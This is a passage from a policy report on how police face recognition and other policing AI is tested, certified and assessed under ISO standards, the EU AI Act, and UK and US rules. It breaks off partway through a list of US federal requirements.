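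If the force had chosen a limit of 1 in 100, the auditor could question whether that suited the risk, but could not overrule it by citing ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no error limit. The auditor would also not have to repeat the test. Two forces with very different error rates could therefore both hold a valid certificate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about a fictional medical company, whose certificate would show that it has an audited process for dealing with AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

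Sampling limits what the auditors can find, even when they check only against the force's own rules. If officers skip the second comparison for 5% of alerts, an auditor who examines 20 randomly chosen records has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no violations. That assumes the records are accurate. If an officer ticked the box without looking at the faces, the record would not show the violation.

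Auditors also have limited time. Certifiers start from the number of people who work with the AI, according to Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, which gives these figures from ISO/IEC 42006:

| People working with AI | Auditor days, organisation that produces AI | Auditor days, organisation that uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 |

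The audit time for a force with ten people running its cameras would start at 3.5 days, whether the force scanned ten thousand faces a year or ten million. Certifiers must also consider complexity and risk, which could justify more time. But headcount is a poor starting point for police technology, because most of the people at risk from a mistake don't work for the organisation.

Checks can be more technical without requiring a full laboratory test. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, for assessing an individual system's technical properties step by step. An assessor using it would at least have to examine the system itself, although the quality of the evidence would still depend on the tests behind it.

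### Who may certify

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers. NABCB's checklist reproduces many of the clauses. Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent, at least four years' work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's work related to AI. They also need 24 hours of audit training and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team must understand the technology being used, such as image recognition, and be able to trace a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed.

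One year of AI experience isn't much for someone judging a face recognition company. The audit team can call on technical experts, and its members must collectively know about data quality and bias, but the checklist doesn't require them to run the client's software.

The rules on impartiality are stricter. A certifier can't advise its client on AI management, data protection, information security or risk, or carry out the client's internal audits under another name. Auditors may point out a weakness but not recommend a particular solution. The certifier must also show that financial pressure does not compromise its judgement.

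These rules address the risk of an auditor reviewing its own advice. They do less about the problem that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, because the client still chooses and pays the certifier. The certifier agrees the dates of ordinary audits with the client, who can object to a particular auditor. Certifiers may make unannounced visits to investigate complaints or follow up on changes, but routine audits have no equivalent of the surprise re-checks used in Gujarat. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of who controls the auditor, this arrangement would get a 2 out of 3.

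Access is partly up to the client. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether any relevant information, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive to show. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that information. If not, the audit can't go ahead until the client provides access. This gives a determined certifier some leverage, but ISO/IEC 42006 names no material that every auditor must see. Clients may also prefer a certifier that asks for less. Ghanem and Al-Bander also point out that the standard doesn't address whether someone could have altered the evidence, or whether an auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit.

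Anyone can ask a certifier whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but the audit findings are confidential unless the client agrees to release them or the law requires it. A buyer can still ask the vendor for the audit report and the statement of applicability as a condition of the contract.

The certificate must state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. A vendor may say that its management system is certified, but may not use the certificate to imply that its face recognition software is. A buyer who sees "ISO 42001 certified" on a product brochure has good reason to complain to the certifier, which must deal with misleading claims by its clients.

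### Standards closer to the product

BS 9347 is a British code of practice for face recognition in video surveillance. BSI says it covers the whole supply chain, from deciding whether an organisation needs the technology to buying, installing and using it. Its six principles include human oversight, privacy and technical robustness. The British Security Industry Association, a trade body, wrote the guide that became the first draft. Security World Market's *World's first code of practice on ethical use of facial recognition* describes the code as "written for the industry, by the industry".

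Installers know a lot about cameras, and a practical code from them could prevent many mistakes. But a trade body is unlikely to recommend limits that many of its members could not meet. British codes of practice also contain recommendations, not requirements, so an organisation that says it follows BS 9347 is mainly describing its own conduct. Biometric Update's *BSI offers code of practice for ethical facial recognition use* reported that the code cost non-members £244 when it came out, which makes it harder for the people on camera to check such a claim.

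ISO/IEC 30107-3 is much closer to a laboratory test. It deals with "presentation attacks", such as holding up a photograph or wearing a mask to pass as someone else. The laboratory reports two error rates:

- the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine, given separately for each type of attack;
- the share of genuine attempts that it rejects as attacks.

Separate rates prevent a vendor from using hundreds of easily detected paper photographs to hide a weakness against masks. But ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no maximum for either rate, so a laboratory could follow it exactly and still report that half the masks got through. Other organisations, including certification schemes for phone and computer logins, have set their own limits.

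If none of 150 attacks with one type of mask succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 2% under the Rule of 3. The test is most relevant to passport gates and secure doors, where an impostor wants to be matched. It is less relevant to police watchlists, because someone hiding from one wants to avoid a match and may be able to do so by wearing a scarf.

### Where governments set a pass mark

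Security equipment has had independent product tests for decades. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, the US Congress barred the aviation regulator from making airlines install explosive detectors until the regulator had certified them. Certification required tests showing that the equipment could find the types and amounts of explosive likely to bring down an aircraft. In Europe, government-approved laboratories test airport scanners using common methods coordinated by the European Civil Aviation Conference, an intergovernmental body. Many of these machines now use software to pick out suspicious objects automatically.

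The Home Office did something similar for video analytics, software that raises an alarm when it detects an event on camera. Its library of test footage, i-LIDS, showed staged events such as a person approaching a fence or someone abandoning a bag. Developers could train and practise on some of the footage, but the government kept a separate set for the official evaluation, so vendors couldn't tune their software to the footage it would be tested on.

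These tests were workable partly because the testers knew the right answer, having put the explosive in the suitcase or sent the actor to the fence themselves. The authorities also knew fairly clearly what the equipment had to detect and could set a minimum. Vendors accepted the tests because passing gave them access to a large market and failing could shut them out of it.

Face recognition meets the first condition, since NPL knew who was in each of its photographs. Britain mainly lacks an agreed maximum error rate and a body that can keep a failing product off the market. Crime prediction is harder to test. Police find more crime where they patrol more, so their records are a doubtful standard for checking predictions, and a laboratory cannot reproduce a month of burglaries under controlled conditions.

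Government schemes also have a drawback. Detection limits for explosives are often secret because a bomber could use them, so the public has to trust the authorities. There is much less reason to keep face recognition error rates secret.

### "Tested against" what?

A vendor's claim can be no stronger than the document behind it.

| Document | What it contains | The most a vendor can claim from it |
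|---|---|---|
| A government specification with a detection limit | A method and a pass mark | This version passed |
| ISO/IEC 19795 or 30107-3 | Rules for testing and reporting | A laboratory measured these error rates in this way |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for an organisation | The management system meets the requirements |
| BS 9347 | Recommendations | The organisation follows them |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027, on bias in AI | Descriptions of bias and ways to measure it | The tester used a method that the report describes |

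The "TR" in the last row stands for "technical report", which gives information but sets no requirements, so no product can pass or fail it. When a vendor says its software was "tested against" such a report, the test may have been thorough and honest, but a buyer can't tell from the phrase what the tester measured, how many faces the tester used or what result would have counted as bad.

Some documents with more formal names are also mostly descriptive. ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems*, a draft technical specification, offers guidance on formal methods, simulation and evaluation. A mathematical proof about one component and a simulation of a whole camera network could both be "in line with" the document, but neither would show how often the system causes the wrong person to be stopped in the street.

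A buyer can avoid most of these problems by asking for the error rates, the settings and the limit for passing that the tester set beforehand. If the tester set no limit, the vendor can't properly say that the product passed.

### Do management audits prevent faults?

Certifiers can reasonably argue that a laboratory test covers one version of a product at one time, while a good management system should make the organisation test again after an update, investigate complaints and monitor its suppliers. Several of the failures described above were of the kind such a system should address. A laboratory may have changed its DNA software after a validation study, and police forces pressed to keep software they knew to be biased. Testing the original version again would not have helped much in either case.

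A management audit might not have helped either. An auditor might have noticed that nobody had validated the new DNA software, but only if the audit sample included that software change and the records showed the missing validation. The police forces' decision might even have passed the audit if senior officers had documented the bias and accepted the risk.

There is little direct evidence on whether certification reduces faults. In their announcements, BSI and UKAS discuss trust and confidence but do not compare faults before and after certification. ISO/IEC 42001 is also only three years old, so few organisations have completed a full certification cycle.

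Research on older management standards offers a rough guide. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, comparing those that adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 with similar companies that had not. The adopters were more likely to survive and grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The companies chose whether to adopt the standard, so some of the difference may reflect better management to begin with. Survival and growth matter mainly to the company and its staff, whereas the person with most to lose from a false match is usually neither a customer nor an employee.

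A police force is better off treating a management certificate as an addition to a product test. The test measures the error rate of one version, and the certificate gives some assurance that the vendor has a procedure for checking the next. The force can strengthen that assurance by writing a retest of the next version into the contract, with a limit on errors and a right to see the results.

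## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Management certificates are voluntary, but vendors will soon need a conformity assessment to sell certain AI products in the European Union. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) adopts a system the EU already uses for lifts, toys and medical devices. Before selling a high-risk product, the provider (normally the vendor) must show that the product meets the law's requirements and then attach a CE mark. An outside organisation, called a notified body, examines the evidence for some products, but providers of most police products examine the evidence themselves.

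### Banned, high-risk or neither

Since February 2025 the Act has banned several practices that matter to police and security buyers:

- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV;
- using faces or other biometric data to work out someone's race, religion, politics or sexual orientation, with a carve-out for some police work;
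- reading the emotions of staff or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons;
- police use of live face recognition in public places, with exceptions.

If national law allows it, police may still use live face recognition to look for particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes such as murder and kidnapping. A court or independent authority must approve each use, but in an emergency police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours.

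Other uses are legal but high-risk. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the five high-risk uses in law enforcement, and the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* lists four at the border.

| Area | High-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely, without their active involvement; sorting people by sensitive characteristics; recognising emotions |
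| Law enforcement | Assessing who may become a victim of crime; lie detection; judging the reliability of evidence; assessing who may offend or reoffend, where the ban does not apply; profiling people during an investigation |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Lie detection; assessing the risk a traveller poses; helping to decide asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people, except by checking travel documents |

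Many common police products are on neither list. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of examples, puts gunshot detectors, weapons detectors, number plate readers and maps of likely crime locations outside the high-risk category because they assess sounds, objects or places, not people. That distinction is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake can do. A false gunshot alert can send armed officers towards a bystander, yet the detector's vendor needs no conformity assessment under these rules.

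The European Commission's *Biometrics* also classifies two uses of face recognition in the same stadium differently. It treats a search of faces from CCTV in the stands as high-risk, but not a camera at the entrance that checks each fan against a list of banned supporters. The Commission reasons that fans actively take part by stepping in front of the camera, which is a generous reading because they have no other way in.

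The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not include DNA-matching software among their examples. A vendor could argue that it resembles the example of software that matches marks on bullets, which is not high-risk because it only compares evidence with a database. A defence lawyer could answer that a likelihood ratio is a judgement about the strength of evidence. The Commission published the guidelines in May 2026 only as a draft, and the courts will make the final decision on how the Act applies.

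Vendors can also exempt a listed product themselves if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting documents, and does not profile anyone. They must record their reasoning and register the product. Since the 2026 amendments, the register entry no longer has to include a summary of that reasoning, but authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

### Military and national security uses

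The Act does not cover AI that an organisation sells or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, whoever the user is. Face search software that an intelligence agency uses only for national security is exempt, but if a police force buys the same software to investigate burglaries, the vendor must comply with the Act. A vendor that sells one product for both exempt and non-exempt purposes must also comply.

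It is hard for outsiders to check how governments use the national security exemption. A government that describes monitoring a protest movement as national security can claim that the whole system falls outside the Act, and the people it monitors may never learn enough to challenge the claim.

### A face recognition vendor goes through the procedure

Suppose a company sells software that compares a still from CCTV with a police database. This is remote biometric identification, so it is high-risk, and the company has to take these steps:

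1. It builds the product to meet the Act's requirements. It must manage risks, use suitable training and test data, make the software log its searches and allow for human oversight. Accuracy must be "appropriate", and the instructions must state it, but the Act sets no maximum error rate. Normally two trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police.
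2. It compiles a technical file describing the design, the data and the tests, with signed test reports and accuracy figures for the groups of people concerned. It must keep the file for ten years.
3. It assesses the product itself or submits it to an outside assessor, depending on the rules in Article 43.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which can be digital. If a notified body took part, the body's identification number goes beside the mark.
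5. It registers itself and the product in an EU database.
6. After the sale, it monitors how the product performs and reports serious incidents. These include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so a wrongful arrest after a false match could count.

The vendor needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which roughly means an unplanned change that affects compliance or gives the product a different purpose. If the original file allows police to choose any match threshold within a range, they can presumably change it within that range without a new assessment. In NPL's tests of Cognitec, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 was enough to produce large gaps between ethnic groups, so an assessor should examine the permitted range closely.

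In an emergency involving an exceptional threat to public security, the police may put an unassessed AI system into service and request permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results.

### When a vendor needs an outside assessor

The EU AI Act may require an outside check for face recognition, but a vendor can often avoid it. The European Commission's *Article 43* lets a biometric vendor that has applied harmonised standards choose between "internal control" and an outside check by a notified body. European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request, and a product that follows them is presumed to meet the matching parts of the law. The vendor loses the choice if the standards don't exist or if it has applied only some of them. If the Commission fills a gap with its own "common specifications",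 following those gives the vendor the same choice.

Under internal control, the vendor checks its own quality management system and technical file, and whether it developed the product as the file describes. A notified body would also examine both, but it could demand more tests or run its own, access the training data and, as a last resort, inspect the model. The notified body's certificate is valid for up to four years.

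| Product and customer | Vendor fully applied the standards | Vendor did not, or none exist |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective face recognition for police | The vendor may assess itself | A public authority assesses it |
| The same software for a stadium's own security staff | The vendor may assess itself | The vendor picks a notified body |
| Individual risk scores, lie detectors or evidence assessment for police | The vendor assesses itself | The vendor assesses itself |
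| Gunshot detector, weapons scanner or crime map | No assessment | No assessment |

Verma and colleagues describe assessment by a notified body as a requirement for biometric systems, but it is required only when the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Providers of other high-risk policing systems do their own assessment, whether or not they apply the standards. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that scores how likely a detained young person is to reoffend, which police use when deciding what to do next. No outside body has to assess the tool before police start using it.

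Under this scheme, a good standard would tell face recognition vendors how to test for bias, which could improve many products, but publishing it would also release those vendors from outside assessment. Whether the benefit outweighs that loss depends on what the standard requires. If it leaves the acceptable gap between groups for others to decide, as ISO/IEC's existing rules for biometric tests do, a vendor could choose a lenient limit and then certify that it had met it.

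### The new deadline

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, dated 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for all the uses in the first table. AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, got until August 2028. The legislators gave two main reasons: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to run the system.

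The amending law sets no date for the standards and says only that the Commission should have supporting measures ready "in due time". ISO/IEC 42001 can't substitute for the missing standards.

Designation of notified bodies was also at an early stage. National authorities must use a set of codes to specify which kinds of AI each body may assess. The amending law introduced these codes and took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original starting date. A body that wants to assess face recognition will need the code for remote biometric identification and probably another for software that processes images and video.

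The delay of the rules from August 2026 to December 2027 may have changed who checks face recognition. If they had applied in August 2026 without harmonised standards or common specifications, every vendor of remote biometric identification would have needed an outside assessment. The standards may be ready by December 2027, which would allow vendors that follow them to assess themselves.

If a vendor lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model afterwards without an assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for products intended for public authorities. Face recognition for a stadium has no such end date, so its vendor could in principle avoid assessment indefinitely by leaving the design unchanged. This gives vendors a reason to keep old designs, even though newer algorithms tend to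 be more accurate.

### The regulator as assessor

When software is going to be used by a police, immigration or asylum authority and needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, carries it out instead of a commercial notified body chosen by the vendor. For police and border products, the European Commission's *Article 74* requires this authority to be the national data protection authority or another body with the same legal guarantees of independence.

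A vendor cannot choose a lenient data protection authority, which removes the problem Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, where auditors competed for business from the factories they inspected. The police also cannot give that authority orders. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the audited party still pays for most third-party audits of algorithms, which scores 2 out of 3 on their scale for control of the auditor. An authority that used public money could score 3, but Article 43 doesn't specify who pays.

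But the authority would later have to supervise the product it had approved. If the software began producing false matches, a thorough investigation might show that the authority's own assessment had been careless. Commercial certifiers are not allowed to audit their own advice, for much the same reason. A government could reduce this conflict of interest by giving assessment and supervision to separate teams, though both would answer to the same head.

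The authority may also lack the expertise to measure error rates. Notified bodies can subcontract specific tasks, so the authority could probably hire a laboratory. It would then matter whether the authority or the police chose the photographs and thresholds.

The amending law sets out a different arrangement for products whose vendor also makes the underlying general-purpose AI model. When such a product needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for it and assigns the work to a notified body. The vendor pays that body directly but does not choose it. The Commission can withdraw the work if the body does it badly.

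### What authorities can see

A market surveillance authority has a right to access the vendor's full documentation and its training, validation and test data, including remotely. To get the source code, the authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to judge whether the product complies, and that tests based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

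Testing a system before examining its code makes sense for face recognition, because large tests usually reveal more than code does. This order suits DNA software less well. Several validation studies of New York's Forensic Statistical Tool missed a hidden step, which was found only when people examined the code. An authority satisfied with those studies would have had no grounds to ask for the code, because the law allows access only once the authority knows that testing has failed.

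Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents. Under the 2026 amendments, they request them from the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay and, if necessary, get the documents from the vendor or the police. These bodies keep any separate powers to ask the police directly. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether someone's rights were violated, they can ask the authority to organise a test of the system.

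### What stays out of public view

The public can see much less, because vendors of police, migration and border products register them in a closed section of the EU database, open only to the Commission and the supervising authorities. Even there, the entry leaves out the system's operating logic, the notified body's certificate and the declaration of conformity. The stadium version of the same software would go in the public section, so a researcher like Radiya-Dixit, who worked only from public documents, could learn more about the football club's system than about the police force's.

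Secrecy has some justification, since a list of police tools might help criminals avoid them, but publishing a certificate's expiry date would probably not help criminals.

Before using a high-risk product, a public body must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. The police have to describe when and how often they will use it, who it may affect and harm, how people will supervise it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how they will handle complaints. They send the results to the market surveillance authority. The amending law lets them refer to parts of their data protection assessment instead of repeating them, which saves work but could encourage them to treat discrimination as a privacy issue. Unlike other public bodies, the police do not have to put a summary in the register, even in its closed section.

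The European Commission calls complaints from individuals "an essential contribution" to enforcement. People can complain about a camera they have walked past, but someone whose photograph came up in a retrospective search may never learn that the search happened.

### The breast implant scandal

Outside assessment has failed before under EU product law. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. The implants carried the CE mark, and TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

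TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It did not inspect the business records, which might have shown what silicone PIP was buying, and it never had an implant examined. When a patient sued, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to inspect records, examine devices or visit unannounced. They had to act only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The EU's medical devices law adopted the same year made surprise audits compulsory at least once every five years.

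The AI Act requires notified bodies to audit the vendor's quality system periodically and allows them to test the product again, but it does not require them to make unannounced visits or to obtain the version a customer is using. A dishonest face recognition company could submit a specially tuned version for assessment and sell a different one, much as PIP listed the approved silicone in its paperwork but used another in its breast implants.

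The police route is better protected, perhaps by accident, because the market surveillance authorities that assess police products can also carry out unannounced inspections and obtain products under a false identity. After assessing a product, an authority could run its test photographs through the copy installed on a police force's computers. A commercial body assessing the version sold to stadiums has no such powers.

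Self-assessment would not have stopped the PIP fraud, because the company had declared that its own implants complied. The case is therefore not proof that notified bodies are useless, although it is sometimes cited as such. A run of visible injuries, followed by an inspection, eventually exposed the fraud. Face recognition errors are less likely to be noticed, because a person who is wrongly stopped often cannot tell whether software or an officer made the mistake.

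### The argument for self-assessment

Lawmakers limited outside assessment partly because existing certifiers knew product safety but had little experience with risks such as discrimination. The delays of 2026 support that reasoning. If every lie detector and risk score had needed assessment by a notified body, useful products might have waited years to be assessed by people who knew no more about them than the vendor.

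Speed is also a reasonable concern, because a vendor that finds a bias in its software should fix it quickly, and a long wait for reassessment might tempt it to leave the old version running. Vendors that assess their own systems can still be fined for breaking the rules, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for smaller companies).

Cost is a weaker argument against outside assessment. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that verification would cost a provider €3,000 to €7,500 for a system worth about €170,000, or under 5% of the price. A proper outside assessment would cost more, because that amount is far too little to pay for a test like NPL's. But one test can serve every police force that buys the product, so even an expensive test is fairly cheap per customer.

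Scarcity is a good reason to start with the most dangerous products, but not to put a stadium camera ahead of a crime-risk score for a detained teenager. It also doesn't rule out checking a sample. If an authority tested a random 20% of self-assessed police products each year, the same share as in Gujarat's re-checks, a vendor with a false technical file would have a 49% chance of being picked within three years (1 − 0.8³). Authorities already have the power to do this, but they would need money and laboratories.

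Random checks would also help the Commission decide whether to extend outside assessment to the other high-risk uses. Article 43 allows it to do so after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Finding out how well internal control works requires someone to test products that their vendors have already passed.

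## Testing and audit rules in the United Kingdom and the United States

Neither Britain nor the United States has an equivalent of the AI Act's conformity assessment. With a few exceptions, a vendor can sell face recognition to the police in either country without first showing a regulator that it works. The police must do most of the checking, under rules that deal more with procedure than accuracy.

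### What British police must do now

Police in England and Wales use face recognition under common law powers, which come from court decisions, within limits set by human rights, equality and data protection law. According to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*, the government accepts that this arrangement is complex and hard for police and the public to understand fully.

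The leading case is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, in which the Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that the force had used live face recognition unlawfully. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the case after twice coming near the force's cameras in Cardiff, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. The court found that the force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, and that its data protection impact assessment was flawed as a result. The force had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to properly consider the need to eliminate discrimination.

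The breach of the equality duty matters most for auditing. The court found that South Wales Police had never tried to establish, directly or through independent verification, whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias. The force pointed out that an officer checked every match before acting on it, but the court replied that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying faces. The court understood the vendor's commercial reason for refusing to reveal details of its training data, but held that this refusal did not excuse the force, because the duty was the force's own.

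A police witness had also analysed 290 alerts. Of the alerts for men, 66% were wrong, compared with 82% for women. The witness blamed much of the gap on two women on the watchlist whose faces resembled many others. The court said these figures couldn't settle the question. The system deleted the data of everyone who did not trigger an alert, so nobody knew how many men and women had walked past, and the false positive rate for each sex couldn't be calculated without those totals.

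*Bridges* made it unlawful for a police force to fail to take reasonable steps to check for bias. But the equality duty governs how a public body makes decisions, and the court set no limit on how much a system's results may differ between groups. A force that commissions a good test, finds a moderate difference and considers it carefully may well have met the duty, although someone harmed by that difference could still sue for discrimination.

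Under the Data Protection Act 2018, police who use biometric data to identify people must normally show that this is strictly necessary. They must assess the risks beforehand and consult the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) if a high risk remains. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) argues that data protection law must remain central to any new system. The law is a useful check on whether police should scan a crowd at all, but it sets no limit on error rates.

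The College of Policing's ceiling of one false alert per 1,000 people scanned is only guidance. It is also an average across everyone scanned, so it can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose 5% of a crowd belongs to a group with a false alert rate of 1 in 100, and the rate for everyone else is 1 in 2,000. The overall rate is just under 1 in 1,000, so the force meets the ceiling even though one group's rate is 20 times everyone else's.

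Essex Police has said that no nationally agreed standard existed for live face recognition. That is consistent with the College's guidance, because a suggested ceiling doesn't specify which photographs a force should test, how many people it should include or how large a gap between groups it should accept.

### The government's plans of November 2026

The UK government consulted on a new law between December 2025 and February 2026 and published its response on 4 November. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the government promises a statutory framework with specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies. An independent oversight body would take over and expand the work of existing watchdogs, monitor compliance and enforce standards. These watchdogs include the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera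 Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a press release from the same day, is more specific about testing. Any technology that law enforcement uses would have to undergo rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. If a force broke the rules, the watchdog could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop it using the technology. Britain currently has no specialist body that can seek to have a faulty system withdrawn from use.

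The watchdog may have less control over accuracy standards than the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* proposed. The consultation described a body that would set standards, but according to the November press release, the watchdog will "advise on standards" and the government will write the code of practice in consultation with it. Ministers who want police to use more face recognition would then decide how accurate it must be. According to the same press release, the government has spent £11 million to triple the number of live face recognition vans.

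The meaning of "independently" is also unclear. The Home Office, as the buyer, commissioned NPL to test its new algorithm for retrospective searches, yet according to the press release the Home Office "has independently tested" the algorithm and shown it to be without bias. NPL's error-free results came from a fairly small group of volunteers and held only within a range of thresholds. The Home Office could accurately have reported "no bias detected at the recommended settings". If the new law lets the purchasing department choose the laboratory and summarise its findings, it will lead to more testing of police technology but little more independent auditing.

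The framework would cover biometrics, face recognition and "similar technologies", including new kinds of overt surveillance. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that it would apply to law enforcement and some safeguarding work in England and Wales, and that systems would need a sound scientific basis, proper evaluation and continuing review. Software that writes police reports or scores a suspect from past arrests might fall outside the framework, because it is not obviously biometric or a form of surveillance. In its response to the consultation, JUSTICE (2026) asked for a definition based on what a tool does, covering anything that identifies, classifies, monitors, profiles or infers information about people for law enforcement. That definition would cover person-based crime prediction, but probably not gunshot detectors.

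Shops and other businesses would get a separate code, so a stadium that buys the same software as the local police could face different rules. The government says, however, that it wants the two sets of rules to be consistent.

### The commissioner's questions and the missing bill

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November, but his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists what they left out: which safeguards will go in the Act and which in the code, who will decide whether a technology works well enough, how national technical standards will emerge, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. Webster had called for powers of audit and inspection as well as compliance, and says more detail is needed to judge whether the body could carry out audits.

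Whether a requirement is in an Act or a code matters because a government can usually change a code more easily. Error limits probably belong in a code, since algorithms improve quickly and a limit that was demanding in 2026 may be easy to meet by 2030. But if the duty to use an outside laboratory and publish its results were only in the code, a later minister could quietly weaken it.

Others wanted stricter rules. PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026), a response from a research project on AI in criminal justice, recommends making specified uses a criminal offence unless the police meet the legal conditions, as British law already does for intercepting communications. It also recommends giving the regulator a permanent role in advising the public. Scotland already has a statutory code for police biometrics, and its commissioner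 can investigate complaints from people whose data the police hold. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Home Office consultation 2025 new legal framework for biometrics and forensics* says this model has worked exceptionally well since 2021. The commissioner is assessing their own office, but the Scottish example does show that such a system can operate within the UK.

None of the English plans has legal force yet. In the King's Speech that opened the parliamentary session in May 2026, the government promised a legal framework, which the campaign group Liberty welcomed while asking for rigorous oversight. The government intends to create it through the Police Reform Bill, but had not introduced the bill when Webster wrote in mid-November. Sessions usually last about a year, according to Ghazi's *What is Before Parliament?* (2026), although the government can ask to carry an unfinished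 bill over to the next session. Until the bill passes and ministers issue the code, *Bridges*, data protection law and the College's guidance continue to apply.

### PoliceAI as builder and checker

The government has moved faster on getting AI into use. In June 2026 it launched PoliceAI, a national centre for developing, piloting and scaling up AI in policing in England and Wales (Perry, 2026, *PoliceAI*). A national centre can employ engineers who understand the software, assemble realistic test data and test a product once for all 43 forces, which few of them could do alone.

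But PoliceAI could not give third-party assurance of its own tools. In standard terms, a check of a tool it had built would be a first-party assessment, and a check of a vendor's product that it was helping forces to adopt would be much closer to a second-party one. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, a separate PoliceAI team reviewing a PoliceAI product would score 1 out of 3 for control of the auditor. PoliceAI's managers would also have a reason to want good results, because the centre's purpose is to spread AI and ministers will presumably judge it by how much AI forces adopt.

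Like any competent developer, PoliceAI should still test what it builds. The conflict arises if forces or ministers treat those tests as final approval. PoliceAI could reasonably run the routine engineering tests while another body sets the limits, chooses an outside laboratory for the riskiest products and publishes the results.

JUSTICE had proposed something like that second body six months before PoliceAI opened. It wants the body's standards to be mandatory and to appear in statutory codes, as the Forensic Science Regulator's do, and it wants a citizens' panel to have a say in them. The body would help forces test tools and make sure their contracts with vendors included the standards. It would have no products of its own to defend, though it would be wise to separate the staff who help a force pass from those who decide whether it has passed. Alex Murray, then the police chiefs' lead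 on AI, was among the proposal's supporters, and he appears to be the Al Murray who now runs PoliceAI. If so, the head of the organisation that builds the tools has publicly accepted the case for an independent standard-setter.

The government's 2025 roadmap on third-party AI assurance takes a lighter approach, relying on developing the market through a voluntary code of ethics for assurance providers, a framework for the skills they need, work on what information they should be able to see, and an £11 million innovation fund. These measures could ease the shortage of laboratories that would make it difficult to assign auditors at random in Britain. But the roadmap doesn't require police forces to hire an auditor, and it gives nobody a reason to choose a strict auditor over a lenient one.

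The way police forces buy technology may also change soon. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), a notice from the House of Commons committee that scrutinises policing, describes a government proposal for a new National Police Service to buy technology centrally. A single national buyer could afford proper tests and would have enough bargaining power to insist on access to the product, but a bad choice would affect every force at once. The committee opened its inquiry on 25 November and is asking what governance police technology needs. Evidence is due by 3 February 2027.

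### Federal rules in the United States

The main American rules on testing apply to federal agencies, such as the FBI and the border agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued them in two memoranda in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

M-25-21 has extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses qualify, including some in law enforcement. For each high-impact system, an agency must:

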